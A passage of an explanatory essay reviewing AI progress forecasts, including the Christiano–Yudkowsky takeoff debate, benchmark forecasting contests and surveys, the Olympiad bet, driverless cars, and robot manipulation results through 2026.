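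Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new method that would make the old calculation irrelevant well before the 2050s. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. No such method had appeared by early 2026, but existing methods had improved so quickly that Yudkowsky's preference for earlier dates still looked sound.

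Cotra assumes that transformative AI will probably follow once developers can afford enough computation. If they trained models with as much computation as she thought necessary and still could not automate research, that would refute her assumption. If computation grew faster than she forecast, that would show only that her date was wrong.

### Big investments and small surprises

Christiano based his forecast on the idea that one team seldom leaps far ahead when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress. Transformative AI would be worth an enormous amount of money, so he expected many people to work on it and each system to be somewhat better than the last. He predicted what AI would do from how well it worked at the time and how fast it was improving.

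In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had offered a test of his claim that large effects would come before superintelligence. If he was right, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

In the autumn of 2021 he and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in a series of online chats, which Rob Bensinger edited and published as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

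The researcher Carl Shulman took Christiano's side in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He noted that AI Impacts had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, and that nuclear weapons were a rare extreme. On the measures of hardware and software he knew, nobody had made ten years' progress in a single year. Shulman attributed much of AlphaGo's apparent jump to DeepMind spending far more on Go than anyone had before. He had bet that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol, partly because of the earlier trend.

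Shulman also looked for parts of the American economy where regulation would not stop AI. He considered manufacturing, warehouses, software, sales and much of finance relatively open, and thought that highly capable chatbots alone could more than double national output. Yudkowsky thought this was too optimistic, since nobody had fenced off a new city for driverless cars even though he believed existing technology would allow it. He expected ordinary growth until shortly before AI ended the world. Shulman replied that past growth figures already include a normal amount of foolishness, and that AI would be powerful enough to have large effects despite it.

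### What a smooth curve might miss

Yudkowsky objected that AI with growing general ability might earn less than specialised products until it was almost able to take over the world. Sales figures and benchmark scores would then rise smoothly and give little warning. He drew an analogy with human evolution. A thousand years ago people were more intelligent than any other animal, but none of them could travel as fast as a cheetah runs. Intelligence was of little use for speed until people had enough of it to build engines, which made them much faster than cheetahs. An investor who cared only about speed would have put money into better muscles and tendons and ignored humans until very late.

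In their conversation of November 2021, Christiano accepted much of the comparison but thought it overlooked that engineers who build robots can use AI to help design them, whereas natural selection could not use human intelligence to breed faster cheetahs. A system well short of superhuman should therefore already speed up the engineers' work. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that such systems would not help much. The disagreement is over how useful AI is to engineers and researchers while it is still less capable than they are, which people can observe.

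Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpreted GPT-3 differently. Yudkowsky thought the percentage drop in loss from GPT-2 was almost useless for judging how far ahead GPT-3 was. He wanted to know how much more data or computation the older design would have needed to catch up. He also thought GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that excellent machine translation must be within reach, if somebody found out how. Christiano expected excellent translation too, but he thought it would come from Google through a series of unexciting improvements. He doubted that even the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, stood out on a graph of translation quality over time. Yudkowsky replied that an invention can be invisible on such a graph and still be essential to later systems.

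Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Its typical scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best for that amount of practice. Yudkowsky at first thought the result flatly contradicted Christiano's view, since DeepMind had worked hard on its own game-playing program, MuZero. One outside estimate was that a version of MuZero would have needed four times as many frames to match EfficientZero's scores.

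Christiano was only mildly surprised. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so little play, which belonged to a small academic group. EfficientZero largely combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning ahead. He guessed that earlier programs had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold improvement was not extraordinary. He also expected small steps most strongly where the stakes were high, and there was little money in learning Atari games quickly.

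He added that an event to which he would have given a 10% chance is weak evidence on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano expects a big jump on 10% of benchmarks in a year and Yudkowsky expects one on 30%. One jump alone favours Yudkowsky by three to one. But if the other nine of ten benchmarks improve gradually, the ten results together favour Christiano by about three to one, because he gave each gradual improvement a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 70%.

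Yudkowsky reasonably replied that if Christiano dismissed jumps on unprofitable benchmarks, he should not count smooth progress on them as support. Most benchmarks in 2021 were unprofitable. Yudkowsky also complained that whenever he proposed a test, he heard that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

Christiano named results that would seriously challenge his view, such as a major AI application that came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He also said he would be truly surprised if EfficientZero turned out to be crucial to robot learning. Shulman suggested looking for sharp bends in the graphs of progress in automated programming or on the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest, that came from a single discovery rather than from more computation. Yudkowsky agreed that such bends were more likely on his own view, but did not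 predict any within three years.

It is harder to say what would refute Yudkowsky, who thought the future mostly unpredictable. Several years of very rapid, AI-driven growth before superintelligence would count heavily against him, but ordinary growth fits both views until quite late. Rohin Shah, who took part in the discussions, doubted that the two could find a bet that would be settled in time, since they expected nearly the same things to happen before the end. They eventually found one, on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

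### When nobody can name the obstacle

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85% in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He used no model but listed six reasons. Joe Carlsmith, the Open Philanthropy analyst whose report Soares was reviewing, replied to most of them.

Soares first argued that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Carlsmith found this argument appealing, but he pointed out that neuroscience had made impressive progress for 50 years and could still be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software.

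Soares mainly argued that people could no longer name specific obstacles to AGI. Around 2006, those who thought AGI was far off could list things machines were unable to do, such as recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. Machines had since done nearly all of them, and when Soares asked for new examples, people grew vague. He also thought that experts can point to specific technical hurdles when a technology is very distant, and that AI had left that stage a few years earlier. Stories about the Wright brothers and the physicist Enrico Fermi gave him the impression that the world looks quite ordinary shortly before a breakthrough, though he admitted that it can look just as ordinary when the breakthrough is still some way off. He knew of no project on the brink of AGI, but would not have been shocked to learn of one.

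Carlsmith objected that people can list the obstacles only when they understand what they are trying to build. Engineers can say what fuel and materials a very fast starship would need, but nobody understood intelligence that well, so a lack of named obstacles might show ignorance more than closeness. He also saw a huge number of jobs that AI could not do, and wondered how Soares would have known beforehand that Go and image recognition were different from the rest. Soares replied that they belonged to a special group, the things a human brain does easily in half a second. He argued that a field whose programs could not make practical use of what a camera saw was clearly not close to AGI. He thought the remaining tasks gave no comparable reason for confidence that AGI was not close.

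Two of his reasons concerned other evidence. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, partly because he did not expect AI to need as much computation as a brain. He had also tried to adjust his expectations until good and bad news about AI surprised him equally often, which left him expecting a great deal of progress. Carlsmith broadly agreed with this last point. Adjusting expectations this way is sensible when forecasting next year's results, but it does not show how many years remain before superhuman AI.

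So the 85% depends mostly on the idea that the last obstacles will be overcome at about the same time. Carlsmith thought machines might instead take over human work gradually, doing short tasks long before long ones. These two views can be tested against each other, because Soares named programming and theorem proving as skills that AI still lacked, and wrote that good versions of them would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". If AI became excellent at both and then spent many years unable to do much other intellectual work, he would have been wrong about how the obstacles are connected.

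## How the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 turned out

Most of the dates forecasters gave for human-level AI are still years away. But in 2021 and 2022 people also made shorter-term forecasts about test scores, competitions and products, and many of these can now be checked. Forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at language and mathematics, while people who predicted driverless cars expected them too soon.

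### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt's group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH, from mathematics competition problems. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

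The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, since most people would score below 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many forecasters thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. On 30 June 2022, Google researchers reported that a language model called Minerva had scored 50.3%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 reached about 95%.

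The forecasters expected the best score on MMLU to reach 57.1% by June 2022, but it reached about 68%, again far outside the range they thought likely. They were closer on the other two benchmarks. AI improved slightly faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, and slightly more slowly at recognising images altered to fool it.

Minerva was released on the last day the forecast covered. A day earlier, the best MATH score was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The timing was a coincidence, but it shows how much the score on a given date can depend on when one team publishes. It doesn't excuse the forecast, because the forecasters had given almost no probability to a jump of this size.

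The contest website may have caused part of the error, because it limited how wide a range of outcomes a forecaster could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who took part, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid another group of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They used software with no such limit, and put the chance of a score above 50% by then at only about one in four.

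A better explanation is that the forecasters were too confident about a benchmark with hardly any history. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and a low score on a new test can rise quickly. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores are also likely to jump in mathematics, because a model that becomes reliable at arithmetic and basic algebra can suddenly solve many problems it used to get wrong.

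In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score turned out to be 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a score no higher than that. The best MMLU score was 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance to that score or lower. Both results were well within the range he expected. He had considered the overall trend and specific ways the scores might rise, such as larger models and better prompting.

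Two good forecasts are a small sample, but others did noticeably worse on the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks Steinhardt and the crowd at Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as the best calibrated, and the professional forecasters in his contest as underestimating progress the most. At one point the professionals' median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

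### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, allows a comparison between people who know AI and people who are good at forecasting. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, generalists who had done very well on short-term questions in earlier contests. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated in mixed groups before submitting their forecasts again.

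The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
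| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but all four results came from the general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from following the news. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% by 2024. They apparently did not allow for Minerva, which scored 50.3% and came out around the time the first forecasts were due.

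On the 38 questions that had been settled, experts answering within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individually, neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The participants who were most accurate on these questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate, so the results are little help in deciding whose predictions about the distant future to trust.

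### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2021 about whether AI would advance gradually or in jumps, made their one bet on the same Olympiad question. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest of six very hard problems for school pupils, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

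Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally would have reason to give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's, because he had given the event twice the probability. If no AI won gold, Christiano's views would merit only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky's, because the two had given that outcome probabilities of 92% and 84%. Christiano added that it might be reasonable to adjust the weights less than this, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the Olympiad.

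In July 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. The Olympiad certified Google's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), while OpenAI had not entered and ran the test itself. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Christiano had also said in advance that such a result would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he would raise them less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 both models failed the hardest one.

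Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a good case that the medal showed little new ability. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25 on a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and the one they failed was rated 50. A year earlier, Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The advance was mostly in reliability, since each model had only one submission and still wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

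The bet is weak evidence about the wider disagreement. Both men thought a gold medal was unlikely, and even the one who won the bet had given it less than a 20% chance. Christiano had pointed out beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in automated theorem proving. A jump there would therefore be little evidence about fields where many teams compete.

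### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a different kind of forecast in August 2021. In his blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, he wrote as realistic a history of the next five years as he could, working out each year from the one before.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rates 19 as completely right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. He did worse further ahead, with two of his 19 predictions for 2022 and 2023 wrong, compared with five of 16 for 2024.

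He had predicted that excitement about AI would build through 2023, that training a leading model would cost more than $100 million, and that revenue would cover the cost. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* notes that all of this happened and that few people were predicting it in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his mistakes. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda that did not come.

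This is an impressive record for such a detailed story. But it is one story, and people probably went back to grade it because it was doing well, so it does not show how often detailed stories about AI come true.

### Right in 2016, wrong in 2022

The best evidence that experts can forecast AI comes from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that the researchers expected many of these within ten years, so people could check how reliable they were.

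In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared AI researchers' forecasts with what had happened. He found that six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six had come later or were overdue. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

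AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022, and this time the predicted dates were far too late. By June 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the new median dates and none had come late. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten champions in 2019.

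Alexander suggests that many respondents had no model of progress and gave whatever delay sounded reasonable. Someone who always answers "in six years" would be right in 2016 about an event that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. If he is right, some of the 2016 survey's accuracy was luck. The answers partly fit this explanation, since the median date for a milestone became three years later over the six years between the surveys.

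The tally of six early and six late also depends on when it was made. In 2016, the researchers' median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. AI had proved famous conjectures by late 2026, about four decades earlier than forecast but too late for a tally made in 2023.

The Metaculus crowd had a mixed record too. Metaculus' essay *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* (2022) finds that AI beat a professional at the strategy game StarCraft about six months before the crowd expected, and also learned to program earlier than expected. The crowd was too optimistic about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long sequences of correct moves before any reward. It was not surprised by AI's results in protein folding and poker.

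### Driverless cars and the sceptic's record

Driverless cars are the clearest case of people expecting too much. The original idea was a family car that needed no driver, but ten years after the optimism of 2016, Americans who want to ride in a driverless car mostly have to take a taxi, and only in some cities.

Brooks had predicted in 2018 that progress would be slow. In mid-2026 he scored all his remaining predictions with dates before 2030. He had written most of them as "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in ten major US cities before 2025, or in 50 before 2028.

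*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes the state of self-driving taxis in mid-2026. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents. Its main rival, Amazon's Zoox, covered a much smaller area. Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. General Motors had closed its service, Cruise, in 2024, the year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

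The cars also need human help. Remote staff tell a Waymo what to do when its software is uncertain, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights at many junctions. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from the staff. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the streets.

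Although many readers in 2018 found Brooks's predictions very pessimistic, he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that they had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall. For instance, he had expected suborbital tourist flights to be running more than once a week by 2026, and they are not. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from a paper already published. Language models fit this prediction, though he admits he had no idea it would be them.

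Brooks's record is good, partly because of how he words his predictions. "No earlier than 2028" counts as correct even if the event never happens, so a prediction in this form can only be wrong by being too pessimistic. He also scores his predictions himself. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo's passengers would probably say they already have one. Brooks does not count services like Waymo's as what companies had promised, because people can intervene remotely. That distinction is reasonable for an engineer, but it means he can be right about the technology even when customers get the service years earlier than he predicted.

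### How the date for human-level AI moved

The surveys of researchers also produced dates for human-level AI. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could take over every *occupation* on the same terms. Researchers gave different answers to the two questions, though the answers should be similar.

| Survey | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation |
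|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares researchers' forecasts from 2023 with those from 2022. The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The date for every occupation moved later and then much earlier, but in 2023 it was still 69 years after the date for tasks. A gap this large suggests that many researchers did not have a settled view, so the 13-year shift may be smaller than the error from the wording of the questions alone.

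Opinion on nearer milestones had already begun to change by 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from that year that included some of the 2016 respondents. It found that researchers expected many milestones sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

A newer survey, from spring 2026, gives a date that looks no closer. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when most panel members would agree that an AI system could outperform 90% of professionals on most of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' overall median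 is roughly 2057.

The comparison with 2023 is loose, because the panel members are different people and were predicting when their colleagues would agree. Still, most experts did not expect the target to be met within 20 years, even though it leaves out physical work, which ought to make it easier. But one of their short-term forecasts nearly came true within weeks. The institute also asked about the *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

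### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts of benchmark scores had meanwhile improved a good deal. In a survey AI Digest ran around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 where it had set a new record.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
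| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

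The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and within 13 points on two more. On Cybench it was 20 points too low, partly because many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of the level they forecast.

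These people were not typical, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. In 2021 such a group would probably have forecast MATH scores more accurately than the professionals did. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later.

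Enthusiasts also sometimes overestimated progress. One participant, who reviewed the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. *2025 in AI predictions* (2025) found that notable predictions made since 2023 about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. Its author warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

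### Do the errors have a pattern?

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated progress on benchmarks, but mainly on tests of language and mathematics. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on tests with altered images, and by 2025 some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low. The popular summary that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate it everywhere in the physical world is therefore too broad about benchmarks.

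The second half is harder to test. Predictions about driverless cars often came from companies that were trying to sell them, while Steinhardt paid his forecasters to be accurate, so the difference could come from who was forecasting. The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because the same people who underestimated AI also made forecasts about physical technology, and those forecasts were too optimistic. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air that year, the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

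These are only two questions, and neither is about AI, but they suggest that deployment delays affect other physical technologies as well as robots. Engineers have to build plants, reduce costs and satisfy regulators for any of them. The overdue milestones from the 2016 survey fit this pattern less well. By June 2023 they included folding laundry, but also phone banking and three kinds of video game, which don't require a body.

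AI advanced quickly in some real-world uses as well as on tests. Revenue from selling access to language models grew much faster than even enthusiastic forecasters expected. A company can offer a better model to all its customers on the day it is ready, whereas Waymo has to add cars and staff city by city.

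## What became of robot grasping after 2021

In July 2021 OpenAI confirmed that it had closed its robotics team, whose robot hand had solved a Rubik's Cube two years earlier. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the company could make huge progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that robotics had too little. GPT-3 had learned from existing text, while QT-Opt's robots had spent months producing their own examples.

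Other companies carried on, and the first large-scale use came in warehouses, where a robot can repeat one kind of grasp all day.

### Picking in warehouses

Amazon's Robin robots lift parcels out of jumbled piles with suction cups. The company's engineers reported in 2023 that the robots handled up to five million parcels a day and had moved more than 200 million during the study. For each pick, the software lists several ways to hold a parcel, and a model trained on about 394,000 earlier picks estimates which is most likely to work. Pinto and Gupta's robot chose its grasps in much the same way in 2015.

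Parcels are fairly easy to lift with suction, whatever is inside them. Robots that handle the goods themselves have arrived more slowly. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them into a chute. It took about 40 seconds per box, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot also had to train the robot on every new product. QT-Opt had handled unfamiliar objects in 2018, but it failed once in 25 picks, which is too often to be of much use to a pharmacy.

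Robots from the American company Figure AI handled almost 250,000 packages in 200 hours of continuous work, or about 1,250 an hour, according to DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026). When one robot's battery ran low or a part failed, another took its place so that work could continue. The figures do not show how often a robot dropped a package or put it in the wrong place.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

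Unlike QT-Opt's robots, which picked up whatever they could, a robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model* can follow instructions. Developers start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, credit Google's RT-2 of 2023 with first showing that knowledge from the web could carry over to robot control in this way.

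Suppose someone tells RT-2 to pick up an apple:

1. A camera takes a picture. The software cuts the picture into patches and the instruction into short pieces of text, and converts each one into a list of numbers.
2. The network processes the picture and the instruction together. It has seen so many captioned photographs that it can match the word "apple" to the right patches, even if no apple appeared in the robot recordings.
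3. The network outputs a string of whole numbers from 0 to 255. They give the distance the hand should move along each of three axes, the angle it should turn about each of them, and how wide the gripper should open. If the hand may move up to 10 cm either way along an axis, one step on this scale is a little under a millimetre.
4. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and moves the arm. Then the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats, between one and three times a second in the largest version.

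The company Physical Intelligence changed the third step in its π0 series. A separate part of the network generates a short stretch of smooth movement all at once by refining random numbers. This allows up to 50 commands a second. Google built Gemini Robotics by applying the same general recipe to one of its largest models.

Google tested RT-2 with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were not in the robot recordings used to train it. It succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. By 2025 Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though the chores were similar to those it had been trained on.

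### Sprints, backflips and socks

The public mostly saw robots perform athletic feats rather than grasp objects. In February 2026, humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts and backflips in a televised gala. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The fastest robot a year earlier had taken more than 20 seconds.

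These are real advances in balance and motor control, but they are weak evidence of progress in handling objects. Brian Machado, who runs the company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything." A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all respond differently when a robot picks them up. The runners also had trouble stopping; according to the newsletter Understanding Robots, they ran into a barrier at the end of the track, and one caught fire.

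In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a better test, a list of 15 handling tasks including opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. An eight-year-old could do most of them easily. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of the tasks within three and a half months, much sooner than Holson had expected. However, its staff first guided a robot through each task many times to produce training examples. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recordings. Even after this training, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks.

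In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, with tasks such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no one who had announced a solution to any of them.

### General models take the controls

In 2026 general AI models, built mainly for writing, coding and reasoning, began to control robots directly. Much of the evidence comes from a benchmark described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*. It has 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, and 18 tasks for real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups:

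- *Generalization* tasks change the lighting, background and target objects, and add up to 25 pieces of clutter.
- *Memory* tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. In one, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot has to pick a matching object from those that follow.
- *Precision* tasks require exact movements, such as putting tubes into a rack.
- *Long-horizon* tasks have many steps.
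- *Open* tasks have no training examples of their own, so the robot has to work from the instruction.

Cai and colleagues at the Chinese company SenseTime and its partners tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these tasks in October 2026. They compared it with π0.5, which had trained on RoboDojo's recorded examples, and with a combination in which π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra could accept, change or reject it. Astra had also studied the recorded examples beforehand and written itself notes and small programs.

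| Group | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both, with recorded examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 8.2% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| Memory | 4.6% | 22.2% | 66.7% |
| Precision | 5.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| Long-horizon | 14.7% | 4.2% | 41.7% |
| Open | 1.7% | 29.2% | 66.7% |
| Average | 6.9% | 15.6% | 54.2% |

The team ran most configurations only three times per task, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Astra was much better at working out what to do, and π0.5 was somewhat better when the movements had to be exact or follow one another in a long sequence. Together they did far better than either alone, though part of the gain came from the recorded examples.

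Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better still in November. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable beat the other general models the company ran with the same control software, as well as most systems built for robots. In Anthropic's video, robots controlled by Fable solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture. DoNews reports that Fable succeeded on 64.9% of the simulated tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. The predecessor's figure may be a mix-up, because Astra also scored 27.6% in one of the SenseTime team's tests.

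### Near-perfect scores in simulation

The SenseTime team also tested Astra under more generous conditions, giving it recorded examples wherever a benchmark had them and, on most benchmarks, up to ten times the standard step limit. Its success rate reached 100% on LIBERO-Long++ and 99.3% on LIBERO-PRO, two tests of tabletop handling, and 98.8% on a subset of SIMPLE, a test for humanoid robots. On RoboDojo, its success rate rose from 27.6% at the standard limit to 81.9%.

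Astra gained so much from the extra steps because it often detected that a grasp had failed, changed its approach and tried again. Nothing in the simulation wore out or overheated during these retries, and the simulation paused while Astra computed. Under RoboDojo's standard limits, which allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the longer limit, an attempt took more than three hours on average. The team estimates a price of roughly a dollar per million tokens, the small pieces of text and image that the model processes. At that price, each attempt with Astra and π0.5 together cost about $19.

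### Seventeen out of eighteen, and none out of eleven

In a harder test, Cai and colleagues connected Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, two-armed robots, wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received no recorded examples, but people or the model itself supplied information about each robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions.

Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts (94%) to pick up and place rigid objects, close to QT-Opt's 96%. But QT-Opt had practised one skill on one type of robot for months, while Astra could stack blocks, nest containers and sort batteries on robots it had not practised on.

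Astra was also extremely slow. QT-Opt's training attempts averaged about five seconds of robot time each. Astra took 7 to 11 minutes to stack two blocks in a box. On the humanoid, it took 75 minutes in one run and 88 in another to pick up a soft toy and drop it back on the table. In a third run, it knocked the toy off the table and could not recover it.

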